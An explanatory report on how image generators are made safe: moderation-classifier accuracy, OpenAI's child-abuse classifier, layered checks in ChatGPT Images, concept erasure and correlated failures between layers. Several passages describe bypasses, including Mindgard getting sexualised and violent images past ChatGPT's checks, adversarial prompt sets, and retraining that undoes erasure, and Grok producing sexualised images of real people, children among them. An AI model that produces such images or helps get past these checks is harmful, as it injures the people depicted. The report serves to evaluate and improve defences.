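
| Harm | Tool | Precision | Recall | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | OpenAI | 98.2% | 30.4% | 0.92 |
| | Rekognition | 64.7% | 70.7% | 0.83 |
| | ShieldGemma | 10.0% | 20.1% | 0.50 |
| Violence | OpenAI | 93.4% | 68.6% | 0.94 |
| | Rekognition | 93.7% | 63.4% | 0.81 |
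| | ShieldGemma | 59.3% | 37.2% | 0.79 |
| Self-harm | OpenAI | 93.3% | 14.9% | 0.95 |
| | Rekognition | 17.5% | 64.9% | 0.71 |
| | ShieldGemma | 9.4% | 58.5% | 0.68 |
| Hate | OpenAI | 3.5% | 4.3% | 0.49 |
| | Rekognition | 100.0% | 6.8% | 0.53 |
| | ShieldGemma | 22.4% | 56.0% | 0.64 |
| Stereotypes | OpenAI | 5.2% | 8.2% | 0.47 |
| | Rekognition | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.49 |
| | ShieldGemma | 9.9% | 31.7% | 0.46 |

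OpenAI's tool and Rekognition both handled violence fairly well, but neither was reliable across all five categories. ShieldGemma's precision on sexual content was surprisingly low, at 10%. About 12% of the 1,500 pictures were sexual, so flagging pictures at random would have given a precision of about 12%. A model built partly to detect sexual images should do much better, so the way the team ran it may be partly responsible.

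### Why a good ranking can go with low recall

OpenAI's tool usually scored sexual pictures higher than harmless ones, yet it caught fewer than a third of the sexual ones. Both can be true because AUC depends only on the order of the scores, while recall depends on how many of the sexual pictures score above the cut-off.

Suppose five sexual pictures score 0.9, 0.6, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, and five harmless ones all score below 0.1. Every sexual picture scores higher than every harmless one, so AUC is 1. But a cut-off of 0.5 catches two of the sexual pictures, while a cut-off of 0.15 catches all five with no false alarms.

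Something similar happened in the test, though the ranking wasn't perfect. The published percentages imply that the tool caught about 56 of 184 sexual pictures, with one false alarm. Given the AUC of 0.92, most of the 128 missed pictures must still have scored higher than most harmless ones. The pattern was more extreme for self-harm, where the tool caught about 14 of 94 pictures despite an AUC of 0.95.

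A score of 0.5 doesn't necessarily mean a 50% chance of harm, and it can mean different things in different products. At a cut-off of 0.5, Rekognition caught more than twice as many sexual pictures as OpenAI's tool but raised many more false alarms. Giakoumoglou and colleagues also calculated the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average precision as the cut-off falls and recall rises. It was 0.77 for OpenAI's tool and 0.54 for Rekognition, so OpenAI's would usually raise fewer false alarms at cut-offs that give the two tools equal recall.

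Developers don't have to use a cutoff of 0.5. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) explains that the model returns a yes-or-no flag for each category alongside the scores. The test applied the 0.5 cutoff to the scores, so a developer who relied on OpenAI's flags might get different results.

Disagreement about what counts as sexual explains some of the misses. The raters could mark a picture as mildly sexual for a suggestive pose or revealing clothes, even without nudity. OpenAI defines sexual content as content meant to arouse sexual excitement, which may exclude many such pictures. When Giakoumoglou and colleagues counted mild pictures as harmless, the tool's recall rose from 30.4% to 44.4%, and its precision barely changed. Judging by these percentages, the tool had flagged only about one of roughly 60 mild pictures. But it still missed more than half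 of the pictures that the raters considered clearly sexual.

Recall also seems to vary between generators. OpenAI's tool flagged 45.8% of all the pictures AbsoluteReality made from sexual prompts, but only 10.4% of those FLUX made. Giakoumoglou and colleagues conclude that the community models are more prone to explicit content. In the labelled sample, however, raters found sexual content in 66% of the FLUX pictures and 54% of the AbsoluteReality pictures. The FLUX pictures may have been milder, or the tool may be worse at recognising sexual content in them.

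For gore prompts, OpenAI's tool flagged 33.2% of the pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Rekognition flagged 76.6%, while the raters found violence in 98% of the pictures they labelled. An automatic check can therefore make one generator look safer than another even when people would judge it less safe. The same problem affects much of the research on training data and concept erasure, which relies on automatic classifiers to count harmful pictures.

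### Why hate and stereotypes went undetected

OpenAI's tool couldn't detect stereotypes because it has no category for them. According to OpenAI, the tool scores images only for sexual content, violence and self-harm. Its hate and harassment categories apply only to text.

Giakoumoglou and colleagues dealt with the missing categories by taking each picture's highest score in any category. A picture of a demeaning stereotype could therefore score high only if it also looked sexual, violent or related to self-harm. About a third of the sample was violent, and most of the violent pictures contained no stereotype. These pictures scored high and ranked above the stereotypes, which probably explains why AUC fell slightly below 0.5. Changing the cut-off cannot correct the ranking.

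The team used the same method for ShieldGemma, which also lacks categories for hate and stereotypes. Its AUC of 0.64 for hate is better than chance, perhaps because some hateful pictures are also violent. Rekognition flagged very few pictures as hateful but was right each time, as one would expect from a tool that recognises a few well-known symbols. It flagged no stereotypes correctly.

Adding a category for stereotypes would help only partly, because people also find stereotypes hard to judge. Giakoumoglou and colleagues measured agreement between raters with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for complete agreement. It was about 0.85 for sexual content and violence, but only 0.62 for stereotypes and 0.61 for hate. The raters disagreed, for example, about a rally with British flags, which some viewers might read as hostile to outsiders, although the flags alone don't make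 the picture hateful. Other hateful pictures contained misspelled or distorted words, which software can easily fail to read, as Kumar and colleagues found with slurs drawn by SDXL.

All eight raters were Greek, and people from elsewhere might recognise different stereotypes. The prompts were all in English and deliberately crude, so the pictures may have been more blatant than those users make when trying to evade a filter. The team tested only tools available to any developer, not the private checks inside products such as ChatGPT.

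Giakoumoglou and colleagues suspect that the tools did poorly partly because their makers trained them mostly on real photographs, but they can't confirm this because they didn't test the tools on real harmful photographs. Their experiment with software that estimates whether a picture is AI-generated gives the idea some support. One detector, trained without explicit pictures, gave safe pictures an average score of 87.6% and extreme ones 79.9%. After further training on social media images, some of them explicit, it gave safe pictures 81.4% and extreme ones 97.3%. Moderation tools might also improve if their makers trained them on more generated pictures of the kinds they miss.

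### Choosing a cut-off when harm is rare

About 12% of the pictures in the test were sexual and 34% were violent. Both shares are usually far smaller in a real service, which lowers precision.

Suppose a service generates a million pictures, of which 0.1%, or 1,000, are harmful. Its check has 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. It correctly flags 900 harmful pictures and misses 100. It also flags 1% of the 999,000 harmless pictures, which is 9,990. Of 10,890 flagged pictures, only 8.3% are harmful. If π is the harmful share of all pictures, r the recall and f the false-positive rate, then

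precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

With π this small, precision depends more on the false-positive rate than on recall. Raising recall from 90% to 100% would increase precision only from 8.3% to 9.1%. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would increase precision to 47%, and cutting it to 0.01% would increase precision to 90%.

Rekognition's 64.7% precision on sexual content means it wrongly flagged about 71 of some 1,316 pictures without sexual content, a false-positive rate of 5.4%. In a million pictures of which 1,000 were sexual, it would catch 707 of them and wrongly flag about 54,000 others, a precision of about 1%. OpenAI's tool would catch 304 and wrongly flag about 760, a precision of 29%, although that estimate is based on a single false alarm in the test. Both tools might do better in ordinary traffic, because the test set contained unusually many bloody scenes, some of which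 may have been easy to mistake for sexual content.

The best cut-off depends on how costly each kind of mistake is. Let M be the cost of showing a harmful picture, F the cost of blocking a harmless one, and p the probability that a particular picture is harmful. Blocking is the better choice if p · M > (1 − p) · F, which gives

p > F / (F + M)

If showing a harmful picture is 19 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, the service should block any picture with more than a 5% chance of being harmful. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the cut-off is 50%.

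The formula works only if the score is a real probability. A developer can test this by collecting pictures that score around 0.3 and having people check whether about 30% of them are harmful. The test has to use the service's own traffic, because a score that is accurate when one picture in eight is harmful will be much too high when only one in a thousand is. The developer may also need a different cut-off for each kind of harm.

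The harm a false alarm does depends on how the service responds to a flagged picture. Someone whose harmless picture is blocked can usually try again, so a generator can block pictures at a fairly low score. Suspending an account or reporting someone to the authorities requires much stronger evidence. A service can therefore block a picture at one score and send it to a human reviewer only at a higher one. At 30 seconds per picture, reviewers would need about 91 hours to check the 10,890 flags in the example.

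### OpenAI's classifier for child sexual abuse material

General-purpose tools leave a serious gap in detecting CSAM. OpenAI's moderation model has a category for sexual content involving minors, but it applies only to text. Hash matching can't detect newly generated pictures. Companies therefore need specialised classifiers, and Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* counts fewer than five on the market. The two that platforms most often disclose using are Thorn's Safer and Google's Content Safety API.

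In November 2026, OpenAI (2026) published the first model card for such a classifier, a document describing how its developers built and tested it. OpenAI released the classifier the same day, as part of a set of child-safety measures it describes in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*. Vetted organisations can use the classifier for free. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), it is the first widely available classifier with a separate signal for whether the material may be AI-generated. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US clearing house for reports of abuse images, helped OpenAI train and evaluate it.

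The offline evaluation used labelled images that the developers had kept out of the training data, and its most worrying result was a racial gap in detection. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) point out in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that the main signal caught 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black people, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups in the card. The classifier was therefore two and a half to four times as likely to miss an image tagged as showing a Black person. If the test images resemble real cases, Black children would get considerably less protection.

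Rodriguez and colleagues want OpenAI to investigate the cause and show improvement. They also note that US racial categories don't measure physical appearance, so the tags are a crude way to find which images the classifier handles badly.

ROOST is a non-profit that makes free moderation software. Its *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) adds that the classifier is weaker on images of the youngest children, and that OpenAI had not tested it on video. ROOST also points to the card's explanation of why precision on test images can be very different from precision in real traffic, which is the base-rate problem again.

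In its online evaluation, OpenAI compared the new classifier with its existing tool on images that users had uploaded. It estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images while finding about the same number of abusive ones. For example, if the old tool flagged 1,000 images and 100 were abusive, the new one would flag 520 and still find about 100. Precision would rise from 10% to about 19%, consistent with OpenAI's estimate that an image flagged by the new classifier was about twice as likely to show abuse.

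That would spare reviewers a lot of distressing work and expose fewer innocent users to suspicion. It doesn't show that the classifier catches more abuse, because both tools could be missing the same images. The comparison covers uploads, so it may not predict how well the classifier works on generated images.

Three companies tested the classifier early, and Newsroom America reports one result from each:

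- At fal, which hosts image and video generators, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown CSAM.
- At invideo AI, which makes a video generator, one in four flagged cases led to a ban.
- SafetyKit, a moderation company, found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children.

These percentages aren't comparable. The 72% is the precision for the most confident flags only, so it doesn't show how much the classifier missed at fal. The ban rate depends on invideo AI's own rules as well as the classifier's accuracy. The 90% is the only recall figure, and it covers only drawings and animations.

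People still have to review the flagged images. ROOST explains that OpenAI approves only organisations that can review flagged content and report it to the national centre. Coop, ROOST's software, does both free of charge and supported the classifier from its first day.

Rodriguez and colleagues praise OpenAI for publishing the unflattering results. One of them, Camille François, works at ROOST, so the praise doesn't come entirely from outsiders. Their main point is still fair. They argue that similar racial gaps probably exist in other classifiers, but nobody can check because the other developers publish no comparable figures. A classifier trained on different material, such as Britain's police database of abuse images, might have quite different weaknesses.

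Independent testing is difficult because possessing the images is a crime in most countries. OpenAI calls for shared, independent benchmarks in its model card, and ROOST has begun its own research, led by the child-safety researcher Rebecca Portnoff, into how accurate these tools are.

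## How are the four defences combined in hosted services and in open-weight models?

A hosted service can use all four defences and update its checks at any time, because the provider controls every step between the request and the picture. A company that hosts an open-weight model for customers can add the same checks, but anyone who runs the model on their own computer can remove them. Only the effects of dataset curation and fine-tuning then remain, and further training can weaken even these.

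### One hosted service, from training data to account review

ChatGPT Images 2.5, from September 2026, uses two generators, Sunburst and Flare. OpenAI trained them on public internet material, partner data, and material from users, human trainers and researchers. It filters this data to reduce personal information and uses classifiers to "prevent or reduce" the use of harmful content, including sexual content involving minors. It doesn't publish an estimate of how much harmful content remains.

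If a user uploads a photograph of a colleague and asks for a change of clothes, a language model first compares the request with OpenAI's policies and can refuse it before it reaches the image generator. If the request passes, a second model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoning model, examines the text and the photograph, and generation stops if it finds a violation. OpenAI trained this model to consider what the user intends as well as what the policies forbid, and it can treat the same words differently depending on who or what is in the photograph.

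Otherwise the generator makes the picture, and the safety reasoning model checks the result before the user sees it. OpenAI does not list editing the generator's weights among these safeguards.

A picture can also carry dangerous information, because current generators can draw readable text and diagrams. OpenAI therefore adapted its biology and cybersecurity tests for language models. It told the generator to draw its working and its final answer inside the image, then graded only the answer. Neither generator reached the level that OpenAI calls High in either field. As a precaution, OpenAI still applies the biological safeguards for that level, so the safety reasoning model checks every input and output against a separate biological policy. OpenAI reports that the recall and precision of these checks are comparable to those of its checks on text, but doesn't give the numbers.

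The last safeguard acts on accounts. Automated systems and human reviewers look for biological misuse across conversations, and OpenAI suspends some accounts where it finds a continuing pattern. Unlike a check on a single picture, this could stop a user who keeps trying after repeated failures. But OpenAI describes the review only for biological risk, so it's unclear how the company treats someone who keeps trying to make sexual deepfakes.

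OpenAI also marks the pictures it delivers with C2PA metadata, which records where a picture came from, and SynthID, a Google DeepMind watermark hidden in the picture itself. Both can help people recognise a picture as AI-generated, but neither prevents harmful pictures.

### How often the whole stack failed

OpenAI wrote prompts to produce forbidden images and tested the complete system on them. An automated evaluation sorted the results into safe images, blocked attempts and unsafe images that the user would have seen. The table shows the results for Sunburst, with the unsafe rate of the earlier Images 2.0 for comparison.

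| Kind of prompt | Safe image | Blocked | Unsafe image shown | Unsafe image shown, Images 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% | 1.64% |
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% | 2.07% |
| Hate | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.36% | 0.36% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% | 1.93% |
| Extremism | 84.6% | 15.4% | 0.00% | 2.56% |
| Self-harm | 76.6% | 22.3% | 1.13% | 1.51% |
| Political | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% | 1.06% |
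| Abuse | 72.9% | 25.4% | 1.69% | 2.54% |
| Violent and non-violent wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% | 2.45% |
| Other | 74.5% | 23.9% | 1.64% | 2.08% |

Sunburst's end-to-end unsafe rate was 1.09% and Flare's was 1.41%, compared with 1.64% for Images 2.0. OpenAI found no statistically significant difference in the share of unsafe images shown, overall or in any category. The clearer change was that Sunburst produced more safe images and blocked fewer prompts.

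Some of the categories are small. The published percentages are consistent with 193 sexual prompts, of which one led to an unsafe image with Sunburst and four with Images 2.0. For extremism, they are consistent with only 39 prompts. If the true unsafe rate for extremism prompts were 7%, a test of 39 would still find no unsafe images about 6% of the time, so the reported 0.00% is weak evidence that the system stops extremist images.

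Sexual and political prompts both rarely produced an unsafe image, but the stack blocked most of the sexual prompts and produced acceptable images for most of the political ones. OpenAI doesn't explain the difference. A sexually explicit request often has no acceptable version that would satisfy the user, so blocking it makes sense. With a political request, the system may be able to draw the politician and omit whatever would break the rules. The political prompts may also have been less likely to produce a forbidden image even without the defences, as Wang, Li and colleagues found for many prompts in I2P.

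The high share of blocked sexual prompts therefore doesn't mean that the checks are better at recognising sexual content. By the same reconstruction, 172 of the 173 sexual prompts that didn't end in a safe image were blocked, compared with 26 of 27 political ones. These figures don't measure recall, because some of the blocked prompts would have produced a safe image if the system had let them through.

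Deepfakes are harder to assess. OpenAI warns that the greater realism of Images 2.5 could, without safeguards, make political and sexual deepfakes more convincing. But it counts compromising depictions of real people under "Other", along with religious satire, attempts to bypass the rules and several other things. The rate for deepfakes could be much higher or lower than the 1.64% for that category.

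OpenAI also doesn't report how often the system blocks harmless requests (over-refusal). The 1.09% is hard to interpret without that figure, because a service that blocked every request would have an unsafe rate of zero. OpenAI doesn't separate the Images 2.5 results by layer either, although its *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) did so for the earlier system.

These percentages do not describe ordinary use, because OpenAI deliberately chose difficult prompts. Multiplying 1.09% by the 4 billion images made each week would greatly overstate the number of unsafe ones. The figure may be too low for a determined attacker, because the test used a fixed set of prompts and an attacker can learn from each failure. At 1.09% per attempt, an attacker would need 274 independent attempts for a 95% chance of at least one unsafe image, according to the formula that Creţu and colleagues use. Someone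 who improves the prompt after each attempt might need far fewer, though the provider might suspend the account first.

The British security company Mindgard demonstrated this in June 2026, before Images 2.5 came out. Its researchers got ChatGPT to produce sexualised and graphically violent pictures, according to Capital FM's *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find*. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but according to the security company Malwarebytes, Mindgard changed its prompt slightly and still got worrying results.

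OpenAI released Images 2.6 in November and lists a separate card for it on its *Deployment safety* page. The figures in the table apply only to the September system and the Images 2.0 baseline.

### Blocking, rewriting and live video

Other hosted services combine their defences differently. *A Safety Report*, an independent evaluation from January 2026, compared Google's Nano Banana Pro with ByteDance's Seedream 4.5. On the T2ISafety benchmark, Nano Banana Pro had a safe rate of 52% and Seedream 40%. Both did badly on violent and disturbing content.

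According to the evaluation, the gap is partly due to how each service handles harmful requests. Nano Banana Pro tends to rewrite the prompt to make the picture safer. Seedream tends to either block the request or let it through unchanged, and the pictures from unblocked requests are often highly toxic or disturbing. A service that depends mainly on blocking therefore needs a second defence for the requests its filter misses. Rewriting prompts can be that defence, but users may then get a different picture from the one they asked for without knowing why.

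Outsiders see only what a hosted service returns, so these descriptions of the two strategies are partly guesses about private systems. The safe rates also can't be compared with OpenAI's 1.09%, because the two evaluations used different prompts and methods of judging the pictures. OpenAI wrote its prompts to test its own policies, whereas T2ISafety applies one set of categories to every product.

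The need for fast responses limits which checks a service can use. OpenAI's Images 2.6 version of Flare can make a picture in as little as six seconds when the developer sets quality to low. VALOR adds 0.6 to 2.5 seconds when it rewrites a prompt, which would lengthen that wait by 10% to 42%, and users would probably notice.

Live video causes a more basic problem because the user starts watching before the system has finished generating the video. McDowell (2026), in *Moderation in Real Time*, explains how Runway, a maker of video generators, has prepared for this. Its ordinary products check the inputs, generate the video and check the result before showing it. For live video, Runway checks the inputs faster, then sends frames to a moderation model while the user watches. If that model finds harmful content, the system stops the stream.

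Runway built the frame check to take under half a second, which still leaves time for a harmful frame to appear. It also checks the complete video before the user can download or share it, because frames that look harmless separately can be harmful in sequence. Services for still pictures may soon need a similar check, because Images 2.6 can make animated GIFs and checking one frame at a time could miss what the animation shows.

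### What happened when Grok edited photographs

Control over every layer helps only if the provider uses it. In early 2026, xAI's chatbot Grok produced large numbers of sexualised pictures on the social network X after the site gained a one-click image-editing feature.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (2026), in *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children*, estimates from a sample that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, or about 190 a minute. The estimate includes 23,000 images of children, or roughly one every 41 seconds. "Sexualised" is a broader category than illegal abuse material, so these figures don't show how many of the images broke the law. They also don't show what share of Grok's images were harmful, since the estimate counts only the sexualised ones.

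Malwarebytes reports that another non-profit, AI Forensics, collected 50,000 posts that asked Grok for images, along with 20,000 images, and classified 53% of the images as explicit. Of the explicit images, 81% showed women and 2% showed people under 18. "Explicit" may cover anything from revealing clothes to nudity, so the 53% isn't directly comparable with the nudity rates in research on concept erasure. AI Forensics reported some of the material to French regulators as possible child sexual abuse material.

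Reporters also tested the service directly. Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts (82%). Five days later it did so for 29 of 43 (67%), even though the reporters had told it that the people in the pictures hadn't consented. With so few prompts, the drop could be due to chance.

The second round is more revealing because the request itself showed that the person had not consented, which a safety check normally can't determine. A language model could have compared that text with a rule against non-consensual sexual images and refused the request without looking at the photograph. A check on the finished picture could also have recognised the sexual content. Whatever checks xAI had in place failed on most of these prompts, although the company could have added stronger ones without retraining the generator.

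The one-click feature probably increased the harm too. Safety tests usually measure the chance of failure per attempt, but the number of harmful pictures also depends on how many people try. Users needed no editing skill or special software, and they could start from pictures already posted on X. OpenAI's combined check of the photograph and the prompt addresses this kind of request, but OpenAI doesn't publish a separate success rate for that check.

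### What is left once the weights are public

The prompt filter and image checker that come with an open-weight model are separate pieces of code, and the generator works the same without them. Developers still have reasons to include them. Many users keep the default settings, and a checker can protect them from explicit pictures they didn't ask for. Companies that build a product on the model can also keep the checks running for their customers.

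Dataset curation shapes a model's weights, so its effects stay with the model wherever it is run. The same is true of a weight edit only if the developer builds it into the released weights. If the developer distributes the edit as a separate LoRA file, users can leave it out as easily as a filter.

Erasure can limit what users make only if the developer does it before the first release, or if the new model is so much better that people abandon the old one. The original weights of Stable Diffusion 1.4, for example, have been public since 2022, so publishing a safer version now wouldn't affect anyone who already has them.

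The operator of a hosted service can change its defences for every user at once. OpenAI could do this when Mindgard found a way past ChatGPT's checks, although its first fix was incomplete. The developer of an open-weight model can publish an update, but each user decides whether to install it.

Retraining is the other weakness, especially if an edited model only avoids the erased concept. Training on captioned pictures of that concept adjusts the weights to better predict the noise in those pictures, and the easiest way for the model to improve is to start drawing the concept again. Nothing protects the earlier edit, because whoever trains the model decides what it should learn. Retraining can even add a concept that was never in the original training data, as the fine-tuning of child-filtered models showed.

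### Erasure designed for public release

*OPSD-Erase*, from November 2026, addresses a more limited problem, in which the user removes every outside check and searches freely for prompts but doesn't retrain the model. The method is meant to make the released model generate something safe in place of the forbidden concept.

The method is motivated by a mismatch between how earlier methods train an edit and how the edited model runs. Each step of generation begins with the result of the last. If an edit slightly changes the first step, the second begins with a half-finished picture that the original model would never have produced. An edit trained only on the original model's half-finished pictures may not work properly on this one, and the errors can build up over the remaining steps.

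OPSD-Erase therefore trains on the half-finished pictures that the edited model itself produces. The developer makes two copies of the original model and freezes one. For each forbidden prompt c₁, such as "a cat on a sofa", they choose a safe replacement c₂, such as "a dog on a sofa". The copy in training draws a picture from c₁, and the software saves the latent xⱼ at each step j. Let μ(xⱼ, c) be the next latent that this copy produces from xⱼ with the prompt c, and μ₀(xⱼ, c) the one that the frozen copy produces. Training minimises

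Σⱼ ½ ‖μ(xⱼ, c₁) − μ₀(xⱼ, c₂)‖²

so that, at every step, the edited model responds to "cat" as the original would have responded to "dog".

The squared difference comes from the KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. Some generators add fresh noise at each step, so the next latent follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². If two models have the same variance and means μ and μ₀, the KL divergence between their bell curves is ‖μ − μ₀‖² / (2σ²). Making the means equal therefore makes the two models equally likely to produce any given next latent. Most open-weight generators add no noise between steps. Their σ² is zero and the formula would divide by zero, so the method drops σ² and keeps the squared difference.

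A second set of prompts, all harmless, helps preserve the model's other behaviour. For a harmless prompt c₃, training uses the same formula with c₃ on both sides, which keeps the edited model close to the original. The developer balances erasing and preserving by changing how many harmless prompts each training batch contains.

To test the explanation, the team measured how far OPSD-Erase and three earlier methods, CA, UCE and SPM, were from the safe update at each step in Stable Diffusion 1.4. CA trains on a fixed collection of pictures from the original model, and its errors grew as the edited model moved further from the original's path, as the explanation predicts. UCE and SPM had substantial errors throughout, while OPSD-Erase's errors stayed small.

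This comparison favours OPSD-Erase because it measures almost exactly what the method trains the model to minimise. It also leaves out ESD. ESD already trains on half-finished pictures from the model being edited, so training on the model's own path can't be the only reason OPSD-Erase does better than ESD. The explicit safe replacement and the training on harmless prompts may matter just as much.

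### How well it worked

The table shows the share of pictures in which a detector found nudity. Unlike I2P, the other four sets contain prompts optimised by attack programs to get past defences. TRCE is another recent erasure method.

| Prompt set | SD 1.4, unedited | SD 1.4, AdvUnlearn | SD 1.4, TRCE | SD 1.4, OPSD-Erase | Z-Image, unedited | Z-Image, OPSD-Erase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I2P | 34.69% | 1.71% | 1.29% | 0.54% | 10.63% | 1.07% |
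| MMA | 79.00% | 0.30% | 1.40% | 0.60% | 42.30% | 0.00% |
| P4D | 83.44% | 1.99% | 1.99% | 1.99% | 46.36% | 0.00% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 59.49% | 6.33% | 1.27% | 0.00% | 41.77% | 1.27% |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | 57.75% | 3.52% | 0.70% | 0.00% | 17.61% | 2.81% |

OPSD-Erase removed nearly all detected nudity from both Stable Diffusion and Z-Image, but its lead over TRCE on Stable Diffusion is small. The percentages are consistent with 79 prompts for Ring-A-Bell and 142 for UnlearnDiffAtk, so TRCE's results there amount to one unsafe picture in each set. The stronger result is that OPSD-Erase, unlike many earlier methods, also works on a newer kind of model. Z-Image uses flow matching, a relative of diffusion in which the network predicts which direction to move to get from noise to a picture.

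Image quality declined only slightly in this test. FID for Stable Diffusion rose only from 27.18 to 27.23, compared with 29.65 under AdvUnlearn. Z-Image's score on GenEval, which tests whether pictures contain what the prompt describes, fell from 61.2 to 59.1.

The team also erased a whole policy, removing seven kinds of content together, including hate, violence and self-harm. This harmed general image generation more. On I2P prompts, the unsafe share fell from 35.6% to 4.0% for Stable Diffusion and from 12.2% to 4.1% for Z-Image, but Z-Image's GenEval score dropped by about a tenth, to 55.2. An adaptation of ESD for Z-Image reached a lower unsafe share, 1.3%, but its GenEval score fell to 14.5, which means it had become much worse at drawing anything users asked for. The team wrote this adaptation themselves, so a better-tuned version of ESD might do less damage.

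Unsafe content may be easier to erase than everyday objects because it is rarer in training data, so the team also tried to replace cats with dogs. Before the edit, Z-Image drew a cat for every test prompt that asked for one. Afterwards, it drew no cats for prompts similar to those in training, and drew a cat for only one of 200 prompts with different wording. Half of those 200 were in Chinese, although all the training prompts were in English. With the ESD adaptation, the model drew a cat for 52% of the reworded prompts.

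The method also worked when the team replaced ten concepts at once, including bananas, candles, umbrellas and wine. A vision-language model detected none of them in the test pictures, and the GenEval score fell only from 61.2 to 60.1. Adding the ten one at a time worked equally well, and later edits didn't bring back earlier concepts. A developer could therefore extend the list when its policy changes without starting again, although the extension would protect only people who download the new version.

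These object tests are easier than enforcing a real content policy because a cat has an obvious replacement and software can recognise it reliably. Neither is true of hateful content, which may be why Z-Image still produced hateful pictures for 4.8% of the relevant prompts. The developer also has to choose each replacement, and a poor choice can teach the model something unnatural or biased. Training takes more compute than with simpler methods because the model has to generate new pictures throughout.

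The main uncertainty is how well the method would resist an attacker who has the weights. The team took its adversarial prompts from existing sets and left attacks designed for the edited model to future work. They didn't test uploaded images, editing tools or control modules, which give users other ways to influence the picture. They also didn't search for input vectors that bring the concept back, as Lu and colleagues did with Textual Inversion, so the low rates in the table don't show that the model can no longer generate nudity.

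The team excluded retraining because it can in principle restore whatever the developer erased or filtered out. OPSD-Erase could still help against the larger group of people who download a model and only type prompts.

### Sites that share modified models

Few people need to retrain a model themselves, because sites such as Civitai and Hugging Face distribute complete retrained models and small add-ons. One person's training can therefore undo a developer's safeguards for everyone who downloads the file. Giakoumoglou and colleagues tested AbsoluteReality and Juggernaut-XL, which are both retrained models shared in this way.

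Studies cited in *OPSD-Erase* suggest that much of this activity is sexual. De Rosa Palmini and colleagues recorded 6.5 million images posted on Civitai between October 2023 and April 2024. Over that period, the share rated above PG-13 rose from 55% to 73%. Wagner and Cetinić examined 40.6 million images and found that the share flagged as not safe for work rose from 41% in January 2023 to 80% in December 2024.

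Most of these pictures may be legal, since the categories include ordinary adult content. Explicit pictures had become the majority of what users shared on this one site, but the figures don't cover what people make with open-weight models in private. A developer who releases a model without considering sexual content would be ignoring one of its most likely uses.

The effects also reach sites that don't distribute models. On Pixiv, a Japanese art-sharing site, Wei and Tyson found that the monthly share of restricted adult works rose from about 20% to over 30% after AI generation became available. By December 2023, more than half of the adult works were AI-generated. The timing suggests that image generators contributed to the rise, although other changes on the site could also have contributed.

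A hosting site can intervene when the original developer no longer can. It can refuse to list a model built to imitate a particular person, remove one after a complaint, or test uploads on a standard set of prompts. The laws that stop researchers from generating child sexual abuse material also limit these tests, so a site would have to rely on other evidence, such as the model's description, example pictures and what is known about its training data.

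Removal makes a model harder to find, especially for people who only browse the largest sites. But users who already have a copy can upload it somewhere with looser rules.

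## Do the layers miss the same images?

The layers miss some of the same images. When OpenAI tested ChatGPT Images 2.0, 27 harmful pictures got past both the prompt check and the image check, compared with about 20 if the two had failed independently. In the same test, the generator's own safety training appears to have overlapped with these checks much more, mostly preventing pictures that they would have caught anyway. Some kinds of harm get past nearly every layer because developers built the layers to detect other things.

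### The product rule

Suppose a prompt check misses 20% of harmful pictures and an image check misses 10%. If they fail independently, a picture that gets past the prompt check is no more likely than any other to get past the image check. The image check then misses 10% of that 20%, so 2% of all harmful pictures get past both. With miss rates m₁ and m₂,

joint miss rate = m₁ · m₂

This rule makes layers look very effective. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) compares one safety technique that fails 1% of the time with ten that each fail 10% of the time. If the ten fail independently, they all fail in only one in 10 billion cases.

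Even checks built by separate teams can fail together, because some pictures are harder to judge than others. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) credits this result to Eckhardt and Lee, who worked on software reliability. Suppose half of all harmful pictures are easy to recognise and half are hard, and each of two checks misses 2% of the easy ones and 18% of the hard ones. Each check misses 10% overall, so the product rule predicts that 1% get past both. In fact 0.04% of the easy pictures and 3.24% of the hard ones do, an average of 1.64%. The full formula has an extra term:

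joint miss rate = m̄₁ · m̄₂ + cov(m₁, m₂)

The bars mark averages over all pictures. The covariance is positive if both checks tend to miss the same pictures, and here it adds the missing 0.64 percentage points.

Programmers have run into the same problem. Knight and Leveson showed that programs written separately to the same specification do not fail independently. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a similar result for programs written by AI. Nogueira and colleagues gave 224 problems to twelve models and combined the programs five at a time by majority vote. The votes achieved less than half the reliability gain that independent failures would have allowed. Many safety checks are now AI models too, so there is little reason to assume they fail independently.

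### Two checks on the same 685 pictures

OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for Images 2.0 gives enough detail to test the product rule on a real service. OpenAI ran the generator on 3,112 prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures and recorded which pictures each layer would have stopped. An AI grader judged every picture ten times, and OpenAI used the consensus. In instant mode, the ordinary setting, 685 pictures broke the rules.

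The card gives the totals and the 60 pictures that only the prompt layer caught. The other numbers follow by subtraction.

| | Prompt layer caught | Prompt layer missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image layer caught | 469 | 129 | 598 |
| Image layer missed | 60 | 27 | 87 |
| Total | 529 | 156 | 685 |

If the layers were independent, the number of pictures that got past both would be about

685 · (87/685) · (156/685) ≈ 20

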